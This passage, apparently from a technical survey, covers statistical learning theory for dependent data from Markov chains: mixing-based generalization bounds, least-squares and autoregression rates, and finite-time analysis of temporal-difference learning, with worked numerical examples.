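A learner can also compute the complexity from the data, using one observation from each kept block. The confidence term is then larger, at 3√(log(4/δ′)/(2μ)) with δ′ = δ − 4(μ−1)β(k). For the AR(1) process with a = 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.26, compared with 0.077 in the first version. Neither figure includes the complexity.

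The convergence rate depends a good deal on exponential mixing. If β(k) decays only like k^{−r}, the blocks have to grow like a power of n, and the paper's bound for kernel classifiers shrinks like n^{−(r−1)/(2r+4)}, which is n^{−1/4} for r = 4. Part of this slowness comes from summing kernel values over all n observations, when the μ widely spaced ones are enough. Summing over only those gives a rate close to n^{−0.4} for r = 4.

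### Separating the mean from the fluctuation

In both bounds so far, the coupling error counts towards the failure probability, so very high confidence requires long blocks. One can avoid this by using blocks only for the mean of the largest deviation and a version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains for its fluctuation. Replacing the blocks then changes a mean by at most μβ(k), whatever the confidence level. Changing one state affects two transitions and moves the largest deviation by at most 2/n. With Paulin's inequality, a uniformly ergodic chain that starts in π satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

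R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ Rad_μ(H) + μβ(k) + √( 18·t_mix·log(2/δ) / n ) for every h in H.

The confidence level now appears only in the last term, where n/t_mix serves as the sample size. If the chain is only geometrically ergodic, the inequality of Dedecker and Gouëzel gives a last term of 2√(M₀·log(2/δ)/n).

Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the smallest training error, is therefore consistent on geometrically ergodic chains whenever the complexity of the model class goes to zero. Under V-uniform ergodicity, the Lyapunov function V affects the block length only through the logarithm of C·π(V), so a poor choice of V does little harm if the rate ρ is good. But the known values of M₀ are so large that this version is useful mainly for rates.

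### Stability, and why deleting one observation is not enough

Unlike Rademacher complexity, which depends on the class of models, stability depends on how the learning algorithm chooses a model from that class. An algorithm is θ-stable if replacing one training example changes the fitted model's loss by at most θ at every possible example. For example, kernel ridge regression with bounded labels has θ of order 1/(λn), where λ is the regularisation strength and n is the number of training examples.

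For independent data, a short argument from stability bounds the expected gap between training and true error. Let z be a fresh example and z_i a training example. The original model's expected loss at z_i equals the expected loss at z of a model trained with z in place of z_i, because swapping the two examples leaves the joint distribution unchanged. By stability, this is within θ of the original model's expected loss at z, which is the true error.

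Exchanging z_i for a fresh example fails on a trajectory, because the fresh example does not depend on z_{i−1} and z_{i+1} the way z_i did. Deleting z_i doesn't help much either. If a record repeats every observation ten times, a model that memorises its data still has zero error at a deleted copy. The AR(1) process with a = 0.9 is a milder case. Given its two neighbours, X_i has a standard deviation of only 32 percent of the stationary value, so a sample without X_i still contains most of the information about it. Also deleting the 21 states on either side raises this standard deviation to 99 percent of the stationary value.

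Mohri and Rostamizadeh therefore delete b observations on each side in their work on stability. They also leave a gap of b before the test point, since they measure the error at a future point given the sample. Each deletion costs at most θ. For losses between 0 and 1 they bound the expected gap between training and true error by

(6b + 1)·θ + 3β(b).

The factor is 6 because there are three gaps and the deletions affect two losses. A larger b reduces the remaining dependence but changes the model more. Under exponential mixing, b of order log n is enough, so if θ is of order 1/n, the expected gap is of order (log n)/n.

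The fluctuation around this mean adds more to the bound. For φ-mixing sequences, the bound uses a McDiarmid-type inequality by Kontorovich and Ramanan, which in effect divides n by (1 + 2Σφ(i))². On the symmetric two-state chain with λ = 0.9, the expression in brackets approaches 10, so n is divided by about 100. With 10,000 labelled states, θ = 1/n and δ = 0.05, the fluctuation term for the long-run error R is 0.41, compared with 0.041 for independent data. For the error at the next step, the theorem gives about 19, even though the loss never exceeds 1, because it counts the effect of a gap of b observations again for each change to a single observation.

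For β-mixing sequences, the proof alternates long kept blocks with short gaps. The model is also trained on the observations in the gaps, and the proof bounds their contribution to the error by their share of the sample. If θ is of order 1/n, balancing this share against the fluctuation over the kept blocks gives an error of order (b/n)^{1/3}, which is slower than the usual square-root rate. Under geometric ergodicity, the later inequality of Dedecker and Gouëzel gives the square-root rate, because changing one labelled state changes R − R̂ by at most 2θ + 1/n.

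### Regularised least squares from an arbitrary start

Kachaiev and colleagues study an estimator with an explicit formula. It predicts the next state by f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ(x) is a list of features of the current state, possibly infinite, and w is a vector of weights. The learner minimises

(1/n) Σ (X_{t+1} − ⟨w, Φ(X_t)⟩)² + λ‖w‖².

The best possible predictor is f*(x), the expected next state given the current state x. The paper measures the average of (f̂ − f*)² under π, which equals R(f̂) − R(f*). The result therefore compares the fitted model's true error with that of the best predictor rather than with the fitted model's training error.

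The finite-sample theorem assumes uniform ergodicity with constants C and ρ. It also assumes that the features have length at most κ, that the second moment of the next state is bounded over all current states, and that the noise has sufficiently light tails. Finally, the model must be well specified, meaning that f* = ⟨w*, Φ⟩ for some w*. If

λ ≥ (8Cκ²/(1−ρ)) · ( √(2·log(6/δ)/n) + 1/n ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a numerical constant, the excess error is at most

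D·(C/(1−ρ))² · ( 2·log(6/δ)/(λn) + 1/(λn²) ) + λ‖w*‖²,

where D depends on the other constants in the assumptions. With λ proportional to 1/√n, the excess error falls like 1/√n, which is the optimal rate for independent data under similar assumptions. Without a well-specified model, the paper still proves convergence to f* with probability 1 if the features are rich enough and λ goes to zero slowly.

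The proof needs no union bound because the fitted weights have an explicit formula, ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)^{−1}ĥ, where Σ̂ is the average of the products Φ(X_t) ⊗ Φ(X_t) and ĥ is the average of Φ(X_t)·X_{t+1}. The proof only has to show that these two averages are close to their expected values under π, which the martingale method does for vectors and operators. The minimum λ ensures that the regularisation is at least twice the error in Σ̂.

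Kachaiev and colleagues suspect that the squared factor 1/(1−ρ)² comes from the proof, and expect a single factor. For a well-specified model, a small rearrangement removes it from the first term altogether. Write X_{t+1} = ⟨w*, Φ(X_t)⟩ + e_t, and let ê be the average of Φ(X_t)·e_t. Then

ŵ − w* = (Σ̂ + λI)^{−1}(ê − λw*).

The noise e_t has mean zero given the past, however slowly the chain mixes, so ê is as small as it would be for independent data. The mixing rate now matters only through the smallest λ the theorem allows, which is proportional to C/(1−ρ). With that λ, the term λ‖w*‖² is also proportional to C/(1−ρ).

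The minimum can be far too large in practice. On a finite state space, with one indicator feature per state, the estimate of the transition probability from i to j is

n(i,j) / (n(i) + λn),

where n(i) counts the visits to i and n(i,j) the transitions from i to j. Take the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.05. The proof uses a total variation norm that is twice the distance defined here, so C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. For 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires λ ≥ 2.5, which shrinks the estimated probability of staying put from about 0.95 to 0.16. It allows λ = 0.01 only from about 610 million observations. Yet the state with the largest estimated probability is the same for every λ, so a learner that only wants to predict the most likely next state loses nothing by the shrinkage.

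For finite chains, the bound does not depend on the smallest stationary probability or the time needed to visit every state, because the error gives little weight to rare states. It depends on the number of states N through ‖P‖², the sum of the squared transition probabilities, which lies between 1 and N and is largest when transitions are nearly deterministic. The paper extends the method to vector-valued states, to systems that depend on the last p states, and to learning the operator that maps a function f to Pf. The extension to the last p states requires the chain of p-tuples to be uniformly ergodic, and its constants may depend on p.

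### How the transient enters

Most of the bounds above assume that the path starts in π, but the least-squares theorem allows any start. The 1/n term in the martingale inequality covers the bias from the starting state, and squaring it produces the theorem's 1/(λn²) term. With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, that term is about 96,000 times smaller than the term next to it.

Kachaiev and colleagues leave open whether the prediction error must include a correction of this kind. Averages do need one, as the AR(1) process started ten standard deviations from its mean showed, but a biased average need not mean a biased predictor. The expected next state is f*(X_t) both during the transient and afterwards, so if the model is well specified, the early transitions are correct examples from an unusual region. If the model is misspecified, the early transitions pull the fit towards a region that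 the chain rarely visits later.

To use the bounds that assume stationarity, the learner can discard early observations. Discarding 59 steps keeps the added failure probability below 0.001 on the two-state chain with λ = 0.9, from either state. The AR(1) process with a = 0.9, started ten standard deviations from its mean, requires 81 steps. The learner needs a bound on the distance from π only for its actual starting state, which is a much weaker requirement than a finite mixing time.

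### The experiments

The paper's numerical experiments use scalar processes X_{t+1} = F(X_t) + N_t, where the noise N_t is uniform between −1 and 1 and

F(x) = αx + Σ (a_k·sin(kx) + b_k·cos(kx)).

Kachaiev and colleagues generate one trajectory of 15,000 steps for training and another for testing. For comparison, they build nearly independent data sets of 15,000 observations by randomly subsampling trajectories of 150,000 steps, using several starting points to check convergence. They fit 25 least-squares estimators with a Gaussian kernel to between 100 and 10,000 observations taken in order, and choose the kernel width and λ by cross-validation. They test each estimator on the test trajectory and the nearly independent test set. A predictor that knows F gives the lowest achievable error.

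When the stationary distribution has one peak and the chain mixes fast, learning from a trajectory works almost as well as learning from independent data at every sample size. With two peaks and fast mixing, estimators trained on a trajectory have higher error at first but eventually match those trained on independent data. Two unequal peaks with rare crossings between them cause the same problem as the slowly switching two-state chain. The estimator can stay biased towards the dominant peak for a long time, and its error varies erratically as the sample grows.

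The experiments support the claim that slow mixing can delay learning, but not the specific dependence on 1/(1−ρ). The paper reports no estimate of ρ for these processes, and the values of λ chosen by cross-validation may be far below the minimum in the theorem.

### Uniform theorems and geometric examples

The theorem as stated does not cover the experimental processes either. If 0 < |α| < 1 and the state space is the whole real line, they are not uniformly ergodic, for the same reason as the AR(1) process. The second moment of the next state is also unbounded. Kachaiev and colleagues describe these processes as geometrically ergodic and list non-uniform geometric ergodicity among the topics for future work.

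The mismatch is easy to fix here because the noise is bounded. Let S be the sum of all |a_k| and |b_k|. A path that starts in the interval of radius (S+1)/(1−|α|) around zero never leaves it, so we can take this interval as the state space. The second moment is then bounded, and the chain is uniformly ergodic if it is irreducible and aperiodic there.

The repair does not work for normal noise, so it does not cover the ordinary AR(1) process. The paper presents linear autoregression as a special case of its class of models, but this case violates the theorem's boundedness assumptions as well as uniform ergodicity, since neither the second moment nor the feature x is bounded. The φ-mixing bounds of Mohri and Rostamizadeh have a similar gap. Their paper offers these bounds as theoretical support for using support vector regression on time series, but an AR(1) series with normal noise is not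 φ-mixing. The β-mixing bounds cover such a series if the loss is bounded.

The least-squares theorem applies to the AR(1) process with a = 0.9 if the drift is clipped at five standard deviations, as before. Let the only feature be the clipped state divided by 5, so that κ = 1. The mixing time is at most 35 steps, which allows C = 2 and 1/(1−ρ) ≈ 51. For 10,000 observations, the theorem then requires λ ≥ 25. The average square of the feature is 0.04, so this much regularisation shrinks the fitted coefficient to about 0.2 percent of its true value. Ordinary least squares on the same observations would estimate the coefficient 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.004.

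## When dependence costs less than the mixing time suggests

Most of the bounds so far reduce the effective sample size from n to roughly n divided by the mixing time, or by a block length of similar size. No method can avoid this reduction for some quantities, but for others it is an artifact of the proof, and a trajectory is at least as informative as an independent sample of the same length.

### Two questions about one chain

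A symmetric two-state chain switches with probability p = 0.05 at each step, and a learner who does not know that it is symmetric wants to estimate the long-run share of time it spends in state 1. For large n, the path average has variance (1−p)/(4pn), which is 19 times the variance for independent observations. Estimating the two switching probabilities, p and q, by maximum likelihood and computing the share as p/(p+q) gives the same large-sample variance. Maximum likelihood is asymptotically efficient in this model, so the loss comes from the dependence and not from using the path average. Ten thousand steps contain only about 500 switches, and the share depends on how long the chain stays in each state between switches.

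Path averages on other reversible chains have the same kind of loss, as Kachaiev, Brogat-Motte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry*.

A learner that knows the chain is symmetric needs only p to predict the next state. The chain switches with probability p at every step, whatever happened before, so the n switching events are independent. Their frequency estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), the same as for n independent coin tosses. For 10,000 steps at p = 0.05, this is 0.0022. At p = 0.005 the chain mixes ten times more slowly, but the standard error falls to 0.0007 (though it grows relative to p).

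Without symmetry, the learner must visit both states to estimate both switching probabilities. This is one reason Wolfer and Kontorovich's lower bound for learning transition probabilities depends on the spectral gap. Their later work, which Ziemann and Tu (2022) discuss in *Learning with little mixing*, shows that the gap affects only how long the path must be at first. When the required accuracy is high enough, the best possible rate does not depend on the gap.

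### Why slower mixing can make estimation easier

In the AR(1) process, the least-squares estimate of a is â = ΣX_tX_{t+1}/ΣX_t². Writing e_t for the noise in X_{t+1}, its error is

â − a = Σ X_t e_t / Σ X_t².

The noise has mean zero given everything up to time t, which makes e_0, e_1, … a martingale difference sequence. For s < t, the values X_s, e_s and X_t are all fixed before e_t arrives, so the terms X_s e_s and X_t e_t are uncorrelated. In equilibrium the numerator therefore has variance nvτ², with no extra factor for dependence, while the denominator is about nv. Since τ²/v = 1 − a², the standard error of â is about

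√(nvτ²)/(nv) = √((1−a²)/n).

In the autoregression Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + noise, the error in estimating the slope a shrinks as |a| approaches 1. A slope is easier to estimate when the X values are spread out. When |a| is near 1, the process retains more of its past noise, so its states spread out more relative to the new noise in each transition. At a = 0.99, the variance of the states is about 50 times the noise variance τ². The noise level doesn't affect the error, because doubling the noise also doubles the spread of the states.

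Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, prove a finite-sample version. If the process starts at 0 and |a| ≤ 1 + ε, the estimate is within ε of a with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

n ≥ (8/ε)·log(2/δ) + (4/ε²)·(1 − (|a|−ε)²)·log(2/δ).

The last column of the table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The two standard errors are for 10,000 observations.

| a | Standard error of the mean, in stationary standard deviations | Standard error of â | Observations sufficient for an error of at most 0.01 in â |
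|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 150,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.0087 | 115,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 33,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.0014 | 8,800 |

The result even covers a = 1, where the process is a random walk with no stationary distribution and 5,900 observations are enough. The error at a = 1 is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, and for |a| above 1 it falls exponentially in n. Matching lower bounds show that no estimator improves on these rates.

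The proof shows only that ΣX_t² is unlikely to be very small, which avoids the mixing argument needed to show that the sum is close to its expected value. Given the path up to time s, X_{s+t} is normal with variance τ²(1 + a² + … + a^{2(t−1)}), so whatever its mean, it is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability at least 0.3. Every block of k steps therefore has a fair chance of adding a substantial amount to the sum, regardless of the earlier path, and a longer memory only increases that amount. A martingale inequality then bounds the numerator relative to the random denominator. Simchowitz and colleagues stress that bounding the two separately would reintroduce a loss for slowly mixing systems.

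For a linear system X_{t+1} = AX_t + noise in several dimensions, the error bound is proportional to 1/√(n·λ_min(Γ_k)), where Γ_k is the sum of A^s(A^s)ᵀ for s from 0 to k−1 and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the noise excites the direction it excites least, so slow mixing improves the bound only if it affects every direction. If A is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0, the system mixes slowly but the bound is no better than for A = 0.

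Prediction does not get easier when a is easier to estimate. Averaged over the states, the excess prediction error is (â − a)²·v, or about τ²/n for every a between −1 and 1, so the large-sample error does not depend on the mixing rate.

### A waiting period for nonlinear models

Ziemann and Tu ask when the same holds for a general class of models. The learner observes Y_t = f*(X_t) + W_t, where Y_t may be the next state and the errors W_t form a martingale difference sequence. From a class that contains f*, the learner picks the model with the smallest squared training error. The argument above for the numerator still applies, so the remaining risk is again that a wrong model looks right on the observed path. This could happen if the model differs from f* only in a region that the path has not yet visited.

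Their condition on the class limits such differences. For every difference g between a model and f*, it requires

E[g⁴] ≤ C·(E[g²])^α,

with both expectations averaged over the path. A class of bounded functions always satisfies this with α = 1. The useful case is α > 1, which the paper calls hypercontractive. If g equals 1 on an event of probability u and 0 elsewhere, both moments equal u, so α = 2 requires C ≥ 1/u. On a finite state space, C can be the inverse of the smallest state probability. Linear functions of a normal variable satisfy the condition with α = 2 and C = 3.

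For scalar outputs and differences bounded by B, the expected excess error is at most

8·E[M] + r² + B²·N_r·exp( −n·r^{4−2α} / (8CG) ).

M is the largest value of (1/n)Σ[4W_t g(X_t) − g(X_t)²] over the differences g, and N_r is the number of functions needed to approximate all differences of size r. G measures dependence using worst-case distances like those in φ-mixing. For a linear model with one coefficient, E[M] is about 4τ²/n regardless of the mixing rate.

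With α = 2, the radius r disappears from the exponent, so the last term decays exponentially fast and only the length of the waiting period, or burn-in, depends on mixing. With α = 1, the exponent is −nr²/(8CG), so r² must be of order G·log(N_r)/n and the mixing time again multiplies the error.

The waiting period in the guarantee can be long. For predicting the next state of the two-state chain with p = 0.05, C = 2, G is about 380 and 13 functions are enough for N_r, so the last term falls below the first only after about 77,000 observations. Counting switches, however, works as soon as the chain has visited both states a few times. In the paper's example of a stable linear system, the waiting period grows like 1/(1−ρ)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the rate at which the powers of A decay.

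Ziemann and Tu isolated the effect of correlation by simulating a 25-dimensional system X_{t+1} = σ(AX_t) + noise, where σ halves negative coordinates and A has largest eigenvalue 0.9 or 0.99. For comparison, they drew each X_t from a separate run, which keeps its distribution but removes the dependence between samples. The ratio of the excess errors in the two settings approached 1 as the trajectory grew, but took longer to do so when the eigenvalue was 0.99.

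The theorem does not require geometric ergodicity, because G may grow with n if the growth is slow enough. It does require a finite-sample bound on worst-case distances, which equal 1 at every lag for AR(1) with normal noise. To cover such processes, the paper clips the noise at a level that a path of the given length rarely reaches. The theorem does not cover classes that do not contain f*, or random walks, which the linear analysis does cover.

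### When the errors are correlated

Suppose that Y_t = θX_t + U_t, where X and U are independent AR(1) processes, both with coefficient 0.9. The linear model is still the best predictor of Y_t from X_t, but the errors U_t are correlated over time. The terms X_tU_t in the numerator have correlation 0.81^k at lag k, which multiplies the variance by 1.81/0.19 ≈ 9.5. With n = 10,000, the estimate of θ is about as accurate as one from 1,050 observations with independent noise. For misspecified linear models, Nagaraj and colleagues proved in 2020 that a loss proportional to the mixing time is unavoidable in the worst case.

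A bound can still include a penalty only for the correlation that is actually present. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) obtains such a bound by combining blocks with Bernstein's inequality. For one function, the leading term then contains the variance of the block sums, and dependence contributes a factor of about 9.5 to that term in the example. A second term has order k/n, where k is the block length.

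The difficulty is making this hold for a whole class. Fast rates for squared error come from looking only at models close to the best one, f*, at some small distance r. Their fluctuations are of order r/√n, but the second term stays at k/n unless closeness on average also limits the largest difference. At the critical distance the two terms balance, and k returns to the leading term. The paper therefore requires, in the bounded case,

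sup|g| ≤ L·(E[g²])^{η/2} for some η between 0 and 1 (η = 1 allowed),

for differences g between functions in the class. The second term then shrinks with r as well.

Smoothness gives this kind of control. Suppose g has slope at most 1 on [0,1] and the inputs are uniformly distributed. A peak of small height h must be at least about h wide, so E[g²] is at least h³/3 and the condition holds with η = 2/3. The condition also implies that of Ziemann and Tu, since E[g⁴] ≤ (sup|g|)²·E[g²] ≤ L²·(E[g²])^{1+η}. For unbounded functions, the paper replaces the supremum with a moment-based norm, which covers linear regression with normal inputs.

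The main theorem assumes a stationary β-mixing process and a class that is either convex or contains the expected value of Y_t given X_t. For a class with d parameters, the excess error after the waiting period is at most a constant times

V·(d + log(1/δ))/n,

where V is the largest normalised variance of a block sum of W_t g(X_t), or a slightly higher moment when the functions are unbounded. The theorem is specific to squared loss, and the restriction on the class has nothing to do with dependence. Minimising the training error can also be suboptimal over non-convex classes when the data are independent.

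The waiting period is again the weak point. For bounded linear regression with fresh noise, Ziemann and colleagues give an explicit condition that requires n to grow like k². If there is one feature, the feature and noise never exceed five times their standard deviations, β(k) ≤ 0.9^k and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 860 million observations times an unspecified constant. The direct argument for AR(1) needs nothing comparable, so the large figure is due more to the generality of the method than to the problem itself.

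### Adding the mixing time instead of multiplying by it

Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, reduces the penalty for dependence in a different way, by using the largest training loss instead of the average. Suppose that every candidate model's loss differs between two data points by at most L times the distance between them. The loss at a new point is then at most the loss at the nearest training point plus L times the distance to it. So, for all candidates at once, the true error is at most the largest training loss plus L times the expected distance from a new point to the nearest training point.

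The learner can estimate that distance from the same path. It measures the distance from each observation to the nearest one at least τ steps earlier, since observations that far apart are nearly independent, and averages the results. This leaves out only the first τ observations. Treating the remaining comparisons as independent adds the φ-mixing coefficient φ(τ) to the bound.

A walk around a cycle shows how many fewer samples Maurer's bound can require than the blocking argument. Maurer uses a rotation with some randomness added. Suppose, for instance, that a walker on 100 positions steps forward with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays put. Its relaxation time is about 51,000 steps, although it visits every position in about 100. Let each position carry a fixed label of 0 or 1, and let the learner memorise the labels. Maurer's bound becomes informative soon after τ steps, where τ must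 be large enough to make φ(τ) small. Here φ(τ) falls to 0.01 at about τ = 213,000. To guarantee an error of 1 percent over all 2^100 labelings, the blocking argument would need about 7,200 kept blocks of at least that length, or some 3 billion steps including the discarded blocks. The learner has seen every label after about 100 steps, so even the additive τ in Maurer's bound overstates the data needed here.

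The conditions are demanding because the process must be stationary and φ-mixing, and the learner must fit all but a few training points, which Maurer's bound can exclude as outliers. Noisy targets rule out such a fit. For example, in AR(1), even the true one-step predictor has a largest squared error of about 15τ² over 10,000 steps, while its average is τ². The data must also be effectively low-dimensional, because the distance to the nearest of n points in d dimensions shrinks only like n^{−1/d}.

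The additive form does not guarantee a small bound for every slow chain. The distance to the path can shrink slowly, and Maurer's worst-case estimate of it contains the mixing time as a factor. If a two-state chain has never switched, the estimated distance is zero, and without the φ(τ) term the bound would give a false guarantee about the unseen state.

### Convergence of the features alone

A learner with a fixed feature map Φ may need only the average of Φ to converge, not the whole distribution in total variation. The 2026 paper by Kachaiev, Brogat-Motte and colleagues, three of whom proved the least-squares theorem in the previous section, assumes that the mean of Φ(X_t) approaches its stationary value at a rate Kθ^t from every starting state. It also assumes a stationary start and an L2(π) spectral gap, which here means that each step multiplies the standard deviation of every function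 by at most ρ < 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the path average of Φ is then within

2‖Φ‖·√( log(4/δ) / ((1−ρ)n) ) + 12·K·log(4/δ) / ( (1−θ)·√(1−ρ)·n )

of its stationary mean, where ‖Φ‖² is the average squared length of the features under π. The convergence rate of the features affects only the second term. The spectral gap still sets the effective sample size in the first, as it must for averages.

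On the symmetric two-state chain with λ = 0.9 and a feature equal to 1 in one state and −1 in the other, the first term exceeds the second from about 15,800 observations. The paper also extends the bound to starting distributions with a suitable density relative to π, which again changes only the second term.

For some chains, the means of features converge even though the distribution of the state does not converge in total variation. One of the paper's examples is X_{t+1} = X_t/3 + ξ_t on [0,1], where ξ_t is 0 or 2/3 with equal probability. From a fixed start, X_t has at most 2^t possible values, while the stationary distribution π gives every single point probability zero. The total variation distance between the distribution of X_t and π is therefore 1 at every t, so the chain is not geometrically ergodic. But the distance between two copies driven by the same noise shrinks by a factor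 of three at each step, so the mean of any feature with bounded slope converges at rate 3^{−t}.

The bound above does not apply to this chain, because the chain has no spectral gap. In base 3, each step inserts a random first digit and shifts the others along, so the expected value of a function of the second digit after one step is a function of the current first digit, with the same variance. For such cases, Kachaiev, Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove a version of the bound that does not require a gap and holds from any start, but the factor K/(1−θ) moves into the leading term. For this chain, with features of slope at most 1, that factor is only 1.5.

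The method also applies to regularised least squares with kernel features. For a stationary path and suitably smooth targets, the excess error falls like n^{−2r/(2r+s)}, the same exponent as for independent data. The parameter r, between 1/2 and 1, measures how well the features suit the target, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how many features matter as the regularisation weakens. With r = 1 and s = 1/2, the rate is n^{−0.8}, compared with n^{−0.5} in the earlier theorem. Besides the spectral gap, the result requires the chain to contract in a space of functions built from the kernel.

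### A sample-size threshold for robustness

The spectral gap also enters only the sample-size conditions of Peter's lower bound on the steepness of models that fit noisy labels. For inputs in d dimensions, any model in the class that fits n labels by a margin ε below the noise level must have steepness at least

(ε/512)·√( nd / (cQ) ),

where c describes how tightly smooth functions of the input concentrate and Q is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm. The chain must be stationary, and each label may depend only on the current input and fresh noise. For a chain with pseudo-spectral gap γ, the theorem requires γnε² ≥ 8,192·log(16/δ), which is the condition for independent data with n replaced by γn/2.

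The Markov version also requires Q ≤ nε√γ/2,709, while the theorem for independent data has no such limit. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.19, the value for a reversible chain with λ = 0.9, this allows fewer than one parameter per 62,000 observations. The original law matters mainly because it implies that a smooth fit needs on the order of nd parameters, far beyond this limit. Any fit that is below the noise level by ε, smooth or not, takes on the order of nε² parameters, up to logarithms, so at ε = 0.1 the Markov version may not cover any model that fits this well.

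## Algorithms that update at every step of the trajectory

The algorithms in the last two sections record a whole trajectory and then fit a model to it. Many others use each observation to update their parameters and then discard it, which saves memory and lets them learn while the process runs. When the observations come from a trajectory, this creates a new difficulty, because the current parameters and the next observation both depend on recent observations.

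### Why the next update is biased

These algorithms use the update θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α·g(θ_t, O_t), where θ_t is the parameter vector, O_t is the observation at time t and α is the step size. The function ḡ(θ) is the average of g(θ, O) when O comes from the stationary distribution. The usual analysis requires ḡ(θ) to point from θ towards the target θ*. If the observations are drawn independently from the stationary distribution, O_t is independent of θ_t, so the expected update given θ_t is exactly α·ḡ(θ_t). On a trajectory, the expected update generally differs from α·ḡ(θ_t) because O_t is correlated with the earlier observations used to compute θ_t.

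The two-state chain that switches with probability 0.05 has a long-run mean of 0 if its states are the numbers 1 and −1. A learner tracks this mean by moving its estimate θ_t a fraction α of the way towards each new value X_t. After a run of 1s, θ_t is positive and X_t is probably 1 again, so the update tends to push θ_t further from zero. In the long run, the expected product θ_t·X_t is αλ/(1 − (1−α)λ), where λ = 0.9. At α = 0.01 this is 0.083, compared with zero for independent values, and the correlation raises the mean squared error of θ_t from 0.005 to 0.087.

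### Looking back by about one mixing time

The standard fix is to compare θ_t with the parameter vector from k steps earlier. Suppose the chain is uniformly ergodic with constants C and ρ, and each update changes the parameters by at most αG.

1. In k steps the parameters move by at most αkG. Replacing θ_t by θ_{t−k} therefore changes the bias by at most a constant times αk.
2. Condition on the state at time t−k. Given that state, θ_{t−k} carries no further information about O_t, whose distribution is within Cρ^k of the stationary one. If it were exactly stationary, the bias would be zero, so the bias is at most a constant times Cρ^k.
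3. Choose k so that Cρ^k is at most α, which takes log(C/α)/log(1/ρ) steps. The total bias is then of order αk.

A smaller step size reduces the bias because the parameters move less in the time it takes for the chain's dependence on its earlier states to decay. In the example, the expected product is at most 2αk + 0.9^{k+1}. At α = 0.01, this bound is smallest at k = 15, where it is 0.49, while the true value is 0.083. At α = 0.001, the smallest bound is 0.092 and the true value is 0.0089. The bound is too large by a constant factor and a logarithmic factor, but its dependence on α is nearly right.

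### Temporal-difference learning

The best-known application is temporal-difference learning (TD), which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988 for estimating long-run reward. A system moves through states s_0, s_1, … and pays a reward r_t on each transition. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … from a start in s, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Separating off the first reward gives the Bellman equation,

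V(s) = E[ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s ].

TD approximates V(s) by φ(s)·θ, where φ(s) is a vector of features of the state. After each transition it moves its prediction at s_t towards the reward plus the discounted prediction at s_{t+1}:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α·( r_t + γφ(s_{t+1})·θ_t − φ(s_t)·θ_t )·φ(s_t).

This is not a gradient step on any fixed objective, since the value it aims at itself contains θ_t. But Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, show that it makes similar progress on average. Let θ* be the point where ḡ is zero, and let e and e′ be the differences between the predictions of θ* and θ at two successive states. Then

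(θ* − θ)·ḡ(θ) = E[e(e − γe′)] ≥ (1−γ)·E[e²].

The inequality holds because e and e′ have the same distribution under π, so E[ee′] cannot exceed E[e²]. (The predictions of θ* equal the true values only if the features can represent them.)

For data from one trajectory, Bhandari and colleagues assume that s_0 has distribution π and that the chain is uniformly ergodic, with sup_s ‖P^t(s,·) − π‖ ≤ mρ^t. Roy and Saminger-Platz (2025), in *Online Learning Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces with β− and φ−Mixing Sequences*, call this uniform property geometric ergodicity and define it as exponential decay of the chain's φ-mixing coefficients.

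A weaker assumption would be enough for the TD proof. The proof averages the distance from π over the distribution of the earlier state, then bounds that average by the supremum. For a stationary chain the average equals β(k), so an exponential bound on β(k) would be enough. With bounded rewards and features, the look-back argument therefore also covers geometrically ergodic chains such as AR(1).

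To keep the updates bounded, Bhandari and colleagues modify the algorithm. Whenever θ_t becomes longer than some radius R, they shrink it back to length R, where R must be at least the length of θ*. If rewards are at most r_max in size and features have length at most 1, then G = r_max + 2R bounds every update. In one step, the expected squared distance to θ* changes by at most

−2α(1−γ)·E[e_t²] + α²G²·(9 + 12k),

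where k is the first time at which mρ^k ≤ α. For independent data the last bracket would be 1. Summing over T steps with α = 1/√T gives a bound for the average of all the parameter vectors. Its predictions differ from those of θ* by a mean squared error of at most

[ ‖θ* − θ_0‖² + G²(9 + 12k) ] / ( 2(1−γ)√T ).

The mixing time thus multiplies the error bound, up to a logarithmic factor. With step sizes that shrink like 1/(ω(1−γ)t), the bound improves to order k·log T/(ω(1−γ)²T), where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. This eigenvalue is small when the features are nearly linearly dependent.

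Suppose the two-state chain gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in one state and 0 for each step that begins in the other, with γ = 0.9 and one indicator feature per state. The true values are 7.63 and 2.37, so R = 8 is large enough, which gives G = 17. The first bound falls below 1 after about 5.4 trillion steps, and the second after 5.8 billion. Yet a learner that estimates the two switching probabilities from 10,000 steps and then solves the Bellman equation has a mean squared error of about 0.014. The bounds are therefore useless for choosing a sample size here, although they do establish how the error scales.

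### Doing without the projection

Practitioners rarely shrink the parameters back, and choosing R requires knowledge of the problem. In the example, a general formula for a safe radius gives 89, although 8 would be enough, and the formula contains the unknown ω. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) traces how later analyses removed the projection. Srikant and Ying removed it in 2019 by showing that the update contracts, but their step size depends on the unknown curvature, a quantity like ω. Patil and others removed this dependence in 2023, but their method discards data.

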